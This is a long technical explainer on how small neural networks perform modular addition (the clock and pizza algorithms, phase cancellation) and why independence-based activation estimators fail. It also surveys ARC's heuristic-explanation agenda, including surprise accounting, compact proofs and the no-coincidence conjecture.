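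| Angle | Size | Remaining phase |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ | 1/2 | none |
| $\gamma$ | 1 | $\varphi_1+\varphi_2$ |
| $2\alpha-\gamma$ | 1/4 | $\varphi_1-\varphi_2$ |
| $2\beta-\gamma$ | 1/4 | $\varphi_2-\varphi_1$ |
| $2\alpha+\gamma$ | 1/4 | $3\varphi_1+\varphi_2$ |
| $2\beta+\gamma$ | 1/4 | $\varphi_1+3\varphi_2$ |
| $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1/2 | $2\varphi_1+2\varphi_2$ |
| $\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 1/2 | $-2\varphi_2$ |
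| $\alpha-\beta+\gamma$ | 1/2 | $2\varphi_1$ |

For the right answer, the first term is 1/2 in every neuron, so across $N$ neurons the first terms sum to $N/2$. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are independent random angles, the other eight terms are as likely to be positive as negative, and their sum grows only like $\sqrt N$. For a wrong answer, the first terms also nearly cancel, because the cosines sum to nearly zero when every frequency appears equally often.

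A wider network of this kind has more copies of each frequency, with different phases, but no new frequencies. Gromov calls this redundancy, and the copies are useful because their errors differ.

### What has to be independent

Treating the phases of different neurons as independent gives a correct estimate, but treating their activations as independent does not. Suppose the modulus is $p=97$, the phases are random but satisfy $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, and each of the 48 frequencies has equally many neurons (worked calculation). If the phases are independent across $N$ neurons, the correct answer's logit has a mean of $N/2$. The unwanted terms have a variance of 17/16 per neuron, so their total has a standard deviation of about $1.03\sqrt N$.

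Now suppose the estimator treats the activations as independent of the label and of one another. Each squared activation has a mean of 1, but the output weight for the label averages 0, so the estimated mean is 0. The estimated variance is 9/8 per neuron.

| Neurons | True mean | True standard deviation | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 240 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
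| 4,800 | 2,400 | 71 | 0 | 73 |
| 48,000 | 24,000 | 226 | 0 | 232 |

The estimated spread is nearly right, but the estimated mean is far off. As neurons are added, the network's answer becomes more reliable, but the estimate's error grows from about 10 standard deviations at 480 neurons to over 100 at 48,000.

For a fixed candidate such as $c=5$ and 4,800 neurons, presuming independence gives an estimate of 3,000 for the logit's variance. The true variance is about 62,400, because thousands of neurons push the logit up together whenever $a+b$ leaves remainder 5. Tracking the covariances between activations would correct this estimate, since a logit is a weighted sum of activations, but not the estimated mean of the right answer's logit, which depends on how the activations relate to the label.

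Both estimates are wrong because $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$. If $\varphi_3$ were an independent random angle, the network would be unable to add, and both estimates would be right on average.

Gromov notes that these weights are far from independent draws, so they are also far from those of the random networks that Wu and colleagues studied. Gromov also trained networks of the same kind, and in these $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered tightly around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained phases also cancelled better than random ones, so even the estimate that assumes independent phases would overstate the noise somewhat.

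### Phases that training aligns and spreads out

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how training produces the relation $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$. They trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. The network applies the same weights to both inputs, so each neuron has one input phase $\varphi$ instead of two, and the relation becomes $\varphi_3=2\varphi$. The trained neurons closely satisfied this. They covered all 11 frequencies, had similar weights, and had phases spread almost evenly around the circle.

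Evenly spaced phases can make the cancellation exact instead of statistical. With squared activations and shared weights, all but two of the unwanted terms have a phase of $2\varphi$ or $4\varphi$, and those two have no phase. Three neurons per frequency, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, are enough to cancel every term that has a phase (worked calculation). For a modulus of 23, this takes only 33 neurons. An estimator that treated the phases as random would predict noise from the canceled terms, although they sum to zero.

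The two terms without a phase are the ones whose phases were $\varphi_1-\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_2-\varphi_1$. With shared weights these differences are zero, so no number of neurons can cancel the terms. They produce false peaks in the logits at $c=2a$ and $c=2b$, half as high as the true one. He and colleagues prove that, with perfectly balanced phases and frequencies, the logit of $c$ is proportional to

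$$-1+\frac p2\,[c=a+b]+\frac p4\,[c=2a]+\frac p4\,[c=2b],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For $5+8$ modulo 23, the right answer 13 gets 10.5, the false peaks at 10 and 16 get 4.75, and every other candidate gets $-1$ (worked calculation). The right answer always wins, and large enough weights make the network as confident as one likes.

The symmetry of the phases also explains a surprising result. He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but with $x$ or $x^3$ it fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. ReLU is the sum of $x/2$ and $|x|/2$. The $x/2$ contributions cancel across neurons whose phases are spread evenly, so only the $|x|/2$ contributions affect the answer.

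Before training, $\varphi$ and $\varphi_3$ are unrelated, so it is correct to presume that the input and output weights are independent. He et al. analysed how training changes this for squared activations and small starting weights. In each neuron, every frequency has its own misalignment $D=2\varphi-\varphi_3$. The growth rate of the weights at that frequency depends on $\cos D$, and the speed at which the phases turn depends on $\sin D$, so $D$ moves towards zero and growth speeds up as it does. The frequency that starts with large weights and a small misalignment outgrows the others, so each neuron ends up with one frequency. The proof covers the early part of training.

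*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the same alignment from the statistics of the training data, and also claims it only for a particular stage of training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the output phase also equals the sum of the two input phases in a generalised form of the task, where each input has its own phase.

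### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small transformers can add without multiplying the inputs. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had its attention fixed so that it could only add the two inputs' vectors. Both learned to place the numbers on circles.

The network with fixed attention uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 is in the direction of 8. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, so opposite directions represent the same answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer fill a pair of opposite slices, and they call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock.

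The coordinates of the midpoint are

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}2\right).$$

The direction gives half the angle that the network needs. To double it, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos2t$, which is never off by more than about 0.17 (worked calculation). ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The logit at one frequency is then approximately

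$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second factor is the clock's logit. The first is the distance from the inputs' midpoint to the centre of the circle, which shrinks as the inputs move apart. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also there, although the sums are different. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but for a modulus of 59 the first factor falls to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite (worked calculation).

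Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only one circle in the embeddings. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$ and was 32.8% overall. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of each isolated circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the ordinary transformer, accuracy with a single circle did not depend on $a-b$.

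This weakness comes from using the same weights for both inputs, and it also occurs with squared activations. If $\varphi_1=\varphi_2$, the three terms without a phase add up to $\cos^2(w_k(a-b)/2)\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$ and the dependence on $a-b$ are two descriptions of the same effect (worked calculation). Gromov's network avoids this effect because its phases for the two inputs differ.

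### How other frequencies cover the weak spots

Two numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle usually lie closer together on another. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention rose from 32.8% to 91.4% with the first six directions of the embeddings, which contain three circles.

The frequencies of those circles are 17, 3 and 44. If each has the same weight, the logit of the right answer is the sum of three factors (worked calculation):

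| Difference $a-b$ | $k=17$ | $k=3$ | $k=44$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The total is lowest, at 0.90, when the inputs differ by 26, so no pair is lost on all three circles. But some pairs remain much easier than others. The right answer leads the next best by 1.06 when the inputs are equal, and by only 0.07 when they differ by 26.

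Zhong and colleagues found a further correction. Each of the three circles had an "accompanying pizza", a circle on which numbers advance at twice the speed, so that opposite points on the first circle nearly coincide on the second. The accompanying circle contributes

$$-\cos\big(w_k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which favours the right answer most strongly where the original circle fails. Zhong and colleagues concluded that these circles matter little in the finished network. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, while the three main circles gave 99.7% in that comparison. They suspect that the accompanying circles were useful early in training and then mostly pruned away.

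In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a larger role for the doubled frequency. They trained the same kind of network with fixed attention and found that most neurons had a weaker secondary frequency at twice their main one, with a phase that produces the same correcting term. This explained why the clock formula fitted the network's logits better than the pizza formula did, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 compared with 0.86, although the network had no way to multiply its inputs. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock.

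A single correcting term reproduces both of the first two figures (worked calculation). Write $u$ for $w_k(a-b)/2$. If the correction has 0.37 times the weight of the main term, the factor in front of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ becomes

$$|\cos u|-0.37\cos2u.$$

This ranges from 0.37 to 0.71 instead of from 0 to 1. The fits are 0.985 for the clock and 0.864 for the pizza.

An estimate that presumes independence between the main term and the correction adds their variances, 0.095 and 0.068, and gives 0.163 for the variance of the factor. The true variance is 0.006, about 27 times smaller. With squared activations, the correction can cancel the main factor's variation exactly, because the main factor is then $\cos^2u$, and $\cos^2u-\tfrac12\cos2u=\tfrac12$ for every pair of inputs.

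### ReLU neurons as sample points of an integral

The rule $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos2t$ uses only a few neurons and is fairly inaccurate. Trained networks use many more, and Yip and colleagues show that together these neurons approximate an exact identity:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a+b)}2+\varphi\Big)\right]\cos(w_kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

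An integral is the area under a curve, which one can approximate by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's input phase $\varphi_i$ determines the rectangle's position along the curve, its ReLU output and output phase give the height, and the size of its weights gives the width. At each neuron's main frequency, the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, as the identity requires.

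Yip and colleagues use this to bound the error from the absolute-value half of ReLU without running the network on every input. The curve for this half is never steeper than 2, so within a rectangle it differs from its height at $\varphi_i$ by at most twice the distance from $\varphi_i$. Adding these differences over all the rectangles, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a bound on the total error. This bound does not depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one pass over the neurons covers every input.

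Yip and colleagues judge the error by dividing it by the average size of the integral, 0.85. A bound below 1 on this scale means the explanation is better than guessing zero for every logit. The table compares their results for the four key frequencies with two calculations, one of a limit that ignores the cancellation and one of the typical error if the phases were random.

| Method | Error relative to the integral |
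|---|---|
| Add the sizes of all contributions, as if none cancelled | about 3 |
| Guess zero | 1 |
| Bound derived from the integral | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Typical error with about 116 random phases and equal weights | about 0.3 |
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The first row comes from replacing every height with its absolute value. The total is between 2.4 and 2.7 for every candidate answer, while the true values range from $-1.33$ to 1.33. A limit that ignores cancellation is therefore useless, since it is nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

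The bound from the integral is more than ten times the actual error in most cases because it ignores a different cancellation, between neighbouring errors of opposite sign. Where neurons crowd together, their rectangles overlap and count part of the curve twice, and where neurons are sparse, the rectangles miss part of it. These errors partly offset each other, but the bound adds them as if they all had the same sign. Yip and colleagues say they do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

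The actual error is also much smaller than random phases would give. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random points would also have a standard deviation about equal to their average gap, so these gaps alone can't explain the accuracy. The weights may compensate, with wider rectangles where neurons are sparse, or the phases may be more evenly spread on a larger scale. An estimate that assumes independent phases would miss either kind of structure.

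Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. These 100 networks contained 358 pairs of a network and a key frequency. All the measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the pairs, and the median bound for those was 47% of the size of the integral. They describe the method as highly labour-intensive, which would have to change before anyone could apply it to larger models.

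### Frequencies as repeated votes

At any single frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one, so the network combines several frequencies. At a frequency chosen at random, a wrong answer's angle is close to random, and its cosine is above 1/2 about a third of the time. Of the 112 wrong answers modulo 113, about 37 have a cosine above 1/2 at one given frequency, about 4 at all of three frequencies, and on average fewer than one at all of five (worked calculation). Each extra frequency removes about two thirds of the remaining wrong answers, so the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

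McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a version of this. Suppose a network adds $m$ cosines with random frequencies, for a modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

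For an even chance of a lead above 20% of the maximum score, this requires 6 frequencies when $n=113$ and 16 when $n$ is a million (worked calculation). The guarantee is conservative, since the five frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues give a lead of 48% of the maximum when weighted equally.

In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer that receives each number as a separate input without a trainable embedding. It learns about $n/2$ frequencies, as the network of He and colleagues did. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Networks can learn to add with one frequency, but they rarely do, because the output for the right answer is then only slightly higher than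 the others.

Combining the outputs of several groups of neurons helps rule out wrong answers only if the groups give high scores to different wrong answers. A second group at the same frequency reduces the noise from the neurons' phases, but it gives high scores to the same wrong answers as the first.

### Which algorithm does a network use?

Zhong and colleagues found that whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends on how strongly it can use attention. They trained transformers with varying proportions of the attention replaced by a constant. Those with little real attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with more used the clock, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the switch to the clock required more attention. Some networks may also use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

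Two measures can sort the networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetry, is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs' vectors. It should be close to 100% for the pizza algorithm, and was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the ordinary transformer. The second, distance irrelevance, is how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends mainly on $a-b$, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the ordinary transformer.

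Many networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues counted the embeddings as circular in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and in between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks to later work.

The most obvious test, seeing which formula explains more of the variance in the logits, is weak. *Grokking Can Be Steered* applied it to artificial logits computed from each formula, and each formula explained 0.81 of the variance in the other's. The figure is a mathematical constant (worked calculation). The two logits differ only by the factor $|\cos u|$, which has an average of $2/\pi$ and an average square of 1/2 when $u$ is spread evenly. The share of variance explained is therefore

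$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2}=\frac8{\pi^2}\approx0.81.$$

A high score for one formula is therefore evidence against the other only if it is well above 0.81. Nanda and colleagues obtained 95% with a sum of cosines, which is high enough to rule out a pure pizza algorithm. But the network of Yip and colleagues scored 98% on the clock formula while its neurons carried out the pizza algorithm with a correction, so even a nearly perfect fit does not show that a network multiplies its inputs.

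Two other statistics do separate the artificial cases. The first is the increase in explained variance from adding the pizza formula to the clock formula. It is 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, but at most 0.0012 for any network in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, about the same as for noise. The second, distance irrelevance, was at least 0.97 in all of these networks. Like Gromov's, they have separate weights for the two inputs, which may be why they show no dependence on $a-b$. Under the standard training method, the clock formula gave the right answer for every unseen pair but explained only 57% of the logit variance, so it is far from a full description of these networks.

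Both statistics depend only on the outputs, however, so a pizza with a good enough correction could be mistaken for a clock. Yip and colleagues could tell the difference because they separated the two halves of ReLU inside the network.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same plan. They compare what all these networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, a neuron with one frequency responds to a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the network picks the answer that belongs to the right set at every frequency. Their evidence is that replacing first-layer neurons with simple sine waves usually left accuracy unchanged,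 in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

This common description may be right, but it would not be enough for an estimator, which needs different cumulants for an exact clock and a corrected pizza even if their outputs are almost the same. In an exact clock, the correct answer's logit is constant because $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$ at each frequency. In a corrected pizza, it is nearly constant because two contributions that depend on $a-b$ offset each other.

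## Giving the estimator the missing structure

Someone who has found the relation that an estimate misses can supply it as advice specifying which covariances or higher cumulants to track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests this for cases where there is no time to compute every covariance. Another option is to change the estimator's variables so that the relation holds by definition. Advice is easier to add to an existing estimator, but a good change of variables can need less information and tolerate larger errors.

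### Which repair suits which structure

The estimator can handle erasure with one covariance, but a change of variables tolerates errors better. When a later component removes 90% of $c$, the estimator can write that component's output as $-0.9c$ and add this to $c$ before computing any variance, which leaves $0.1c$. A 1% error in the 0.9 then gives a variance of $1+100\times0.091^2\approx1.83$ instead of 2, while a 1% error in the covariance could give 0.2 (worked calculation). No error in the 0.9 can make the variance negative. The layers in between may still read $c$, so the estimator has to keep it as a variable until the later component has acted.

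The same repair works for head L0H2 if the estimator represents the later heads' contribution as $-0.613$ times L0H2's contribution plus an uncorrelated remainder. But Janiak and colleagues measured that slope by running the model, and an estimator that works from the weights would have to derive it.

A shared variable is the right structure for redundant copies. If each copy is a signal $s$ plus its own noise, and $s$ and each noise term have variance 1, the estimator can carry $s$ forward and treat only the noise as independent. This also works for probabilities that involve many copies at once, which are hard to calculate even when every covariance is known. For example, four copies are all positive exactly when $-s$ is smaller than all four noise terms. These five numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so the chance that $-s$ is the smallest is 1/5 (worked calculation).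 Assuming the copies are independent gives 1/16. For 100 copies, the true probability is 1/101 and the independence estimate is $2^{-100}$.

Trigonometric circuits benefit most from a change of variables. In the network that adds modulo 113, the estimator needs 20 third cumulants to get the correct logit's mean. To get the variance, it needs another 15 fourth cumulants, three per key frequency, and must also be given that $a+b$ and the label $y$ have the same angles. If it instead records $a$, $b$ and $y$ as positions on a circle with 113 steps, then $a+b-y$ is zero steps on every input, each of the five cosines is 1, and the logit is 5 with no variance (worked calculation).

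The pizza algorithm needs two such positions because its logits depend on both $a+b$ and $a-b$. For an odd modulus, $a+b$ and $a-b$ are independent when the inputs are random. An estimator for the network that adds modulo 59 can therefore average the right answer's logit over 59 values of $a-b$ instead of 3,481 pairs of inputs. The correcting term that Yip and colleagues found doesn't complicate this average, because it is a function of the same $a-b$ as the term it corrects.

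These variables are exact only for the ideal formulas. In the real network, the sum of cosines leaves 5% of the logit variance unexplained, and an estimator that ignored this remainder would understate its uncertainty. Someone also has to find the right variables, which for modular multiplication meant sorting the numbers in an unfamiliar order.

In Gromov's network, the crucial relation is between weights, whose phases satisfy $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$. An idea from ARC (2026) suits this case: the advice would describe a structured distribution of weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. Here the advice would be to draw $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ at random and add them to get $\varphi_3$. For 4,800 neurons, this gives the correct mean (2,400) and standard deviation (71) for the right answer's logit. ARC doubts that the idea works in general exactly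 as stated, because a model might first apply to its weights a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The advice would then have to describe the function's output instead of the weights.

### Charging for an explanation

With enough advice, any estimate can be made to match a known answer, so advice needs a price. Hilton (2024) proposes one, called surprise accounting, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

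$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term increases with every free choice in the explanation and every check that works out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the result still is given the explanation. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin flip.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

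| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is a coin flip. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR leaves $256\log_2(4/3)\approx106.25$ bits.

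The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two has a NOT, so they are always opposite, with a correlation of $-1$. In later layers, both have a NOT or neither does. If the AND and OR gates are otherwise random, the correlation halves at each layer and reaches $-0.125$ at the final gate. That raises the estimated probability of TRUE from 0.75 to $0.75+0.25\times0.125\approx0.78$. The explanation takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of inputs, and saves only slightly more than that.

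Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Since NOT ($x$ AND $y$) is the same as (NOT $x$) OR (NOT $y$), the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so nothing surprising is left. Hilton had built the circuit by copying and negating a random top half, so there was no further structure to find.

Knowing the pattern of AND and OR gates doesn't help without the pattern of NOT gates. If the NOT gates seem random, the AND/OR pattern produces no correlation on average, and the seven bits needed to describe it raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25 (worked calculation). Someone who added one observation at a time and kept only those that clearly helped could therefore stop at about 107 bits and never reach 23. The same is true of exact cancellation, where a detailed account of $c$ doesn't improve the estimate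 of $s+c-c$ until it also covers $-c$.

For a network that adds modulo 113, getting all 12,769 answers right carries $12{,}769\times\log_2113\approx87{,}000$ bits of surprise (worked calculation). Specifying five key frequencies out of 56 takes only about 22 bits. The full trigonometric explanation takes many more, because it also includes every check that the weights follow waves at those frequencies. A network that has memorised its answers may have no explanation that takes fewer bits than a lookup table, and ARC accepts the table in that case.

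### Proofs and unexplained noise

A proof is stricter than a heuristic explanation because no later discovery can overturn it. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to ARC, which supported the work, they trained a small transformer to output the largest of a few whole numbers and constructed several proofs that each give a lower bound on its accuracy.

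The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a tighter bound for the same length. But even the best bounds become looser as the proofs get shorter. ARC attributes this to the parts of the network that the proof doesn't explain, because the bound has to cover the worst case for every way those parts could interact, however incidental.

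Suppose the right answer's score leads every other by 5, and 100 unexplained terms each add 0.1 to that lead or subtract 0.1 from it. In the worst case they subtract 10, so the proof can't show that any answer is right, and its lower bound on accuracy is 0%. If the signs are unrelated, the total has a standard deviation of only 1, and the noise reverses the lead about 3 times in 10 million. With 10,000 terms of size 0.01, the standard deviation is still 1, but the worst case grows to 100. The bound that Yip and colleagues derived for modular addition is loose for the same reason, because it adds up the sizes of errors that mostly offset one another.

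The heuristic estimate fails if the terms are copies of one another. All 100 then have the same sign, so the total is $+10$ or $-10$ and the network is wrong half the time. The proof's bound of 0% still holds, though it is useless.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) gives a heuristic estimate of the same model's accuracy. The estimate roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

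ARC defends this approach with an example from image recognition, in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. To prove anything about the later neuron, one would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the early neuron's signal. ARC considers it reasonable to assume there is none until someone points one out. This assumption is riskier in language models, where some components do counteract earlier ones. For example, the attention head L10H7 lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict, and neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other.

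### Does every exact regularity have a short explanation?

Mathematicians often believe that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle, and Eric Neyman made it a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$ (worked calculation). A circuit that flips every bit has no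 such cases, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

Neyman conjectures that some efficient checking procedure can recognise all such reasons. For every circuit with the property, there should be a reasonably short piece of advice that makes the checker accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice should make it accept. ("Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

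The checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Its chance of having the property is about $1/e$, or 37%. The checker must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, so it will also accept some that don't. If the conjecture required the checker to reject 100% of random circuits instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which is an open question but which most computer scientists think is false.

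Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, it implies much stronger versions of itself. Even if the conjecture is true, the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith in the idea that neural networks can be explained, and may change direction.

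The matching sampling principle is a similar conjecture about averages. It holds that every network architecture has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

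In ARC's example, mean propagation predicts an average output of 0 for a network that takes $n$ bits, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has no argument that the other inputs also give 1, so it must keep their predicted average at 0 and estimate $100/2^n$, which is about 0.0001 for 20 bits. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and an estimator given that explanation can estimate 1.

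Some regularities have no explanation beyond chance. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit's average output is 0.49 instead of the expected 0.5. The cause might be inputs that several gates share, as in the three-input circuit, and the explanation would then consist of identifying them. But the output might also depend on only 10 of the 100 input bits and happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then include which ten bits matter, but the estimator has to run all 1,024 cases to find the average. If the output were 1 in all 1,024 cases, chance would not be a plausible explanation, since the probability of that is $2^{-1024}$ (worked calculation). With only three relevant bits, the probability of a 1 in all eight cases is 1 in 256, so a small exact regularity can easily be an accident.

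One could also cheat with an explanation that just gives the average. ARC prevents this by requiring the estimator to do well on average over many related questions about the network, with too many answers for the explanation to list.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match or beat any estimation procedure, not just sampling, if the estimator also has a record of how training or selection produced the weights.

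### Finding the explanation

A short explanation may exist and still be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a circuit that adds $c$ and later subtracts it, the output would still be exactly $s$, but nobody could find the matching terms. The original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it would still be a short explanation, because anyone who had them could repeat the scrambling and compare the results. Scrambled circuits are therefore evidence that we can't find every explanation from the finished weights, but they give no reason to doubt that the explanations exist.

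ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. In the version of the principle it calls "train and explain", a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes about as long as training itself.

It is unclear what form the explanation should take. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's personal view, discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the network completely, but using this description requires repeating the whole training. The post suggests adding a series of longer programs that take less time to run. It describes these ideas as half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case.

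Training can also produce results that have no structural reason. If training consists of trying 1,000 random networks and keeping the one with the highest average output, that average will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for random networks (worked calculation). ARC would let the explanation state that this selection took place, even though the estimator can't check it.

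Searching for explanations can also be hard, even when the objective is easy to compute. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that, given a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations becomes a search problem with such an objective. Hilton suggests using gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains networks, to minimise total surprise. But a million activations have about $1.7\times10^{17}$ third cumulants (worked calculation), and Hilton's circuit contains a pattern that doesn't help until the search has found another.

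In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi explains why he became sceptical after a little more than a year as a researcher at ARC. One of his main objections concerns capacity allocation, or deciding how much of a limited explanation to devote to each part of a network's behaviour. ARC plans to score explanations by how much they help with what matters, and to build them piece by piece through a search with a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi argues that nobody can explain anything interesting without solving capacity allocation, that it "seems extremely hard", and that ARC doesn't know how to do it.

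One reply from ARC's side is that explaining purely computational systems is now a clean subproblem. ARC can't excuse a failure there by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. This makes the programme easier to test but does not solve capacity allocation. ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough to test whether anyone can explain a trained network completely. The family ARC has studied most is a set of recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step.

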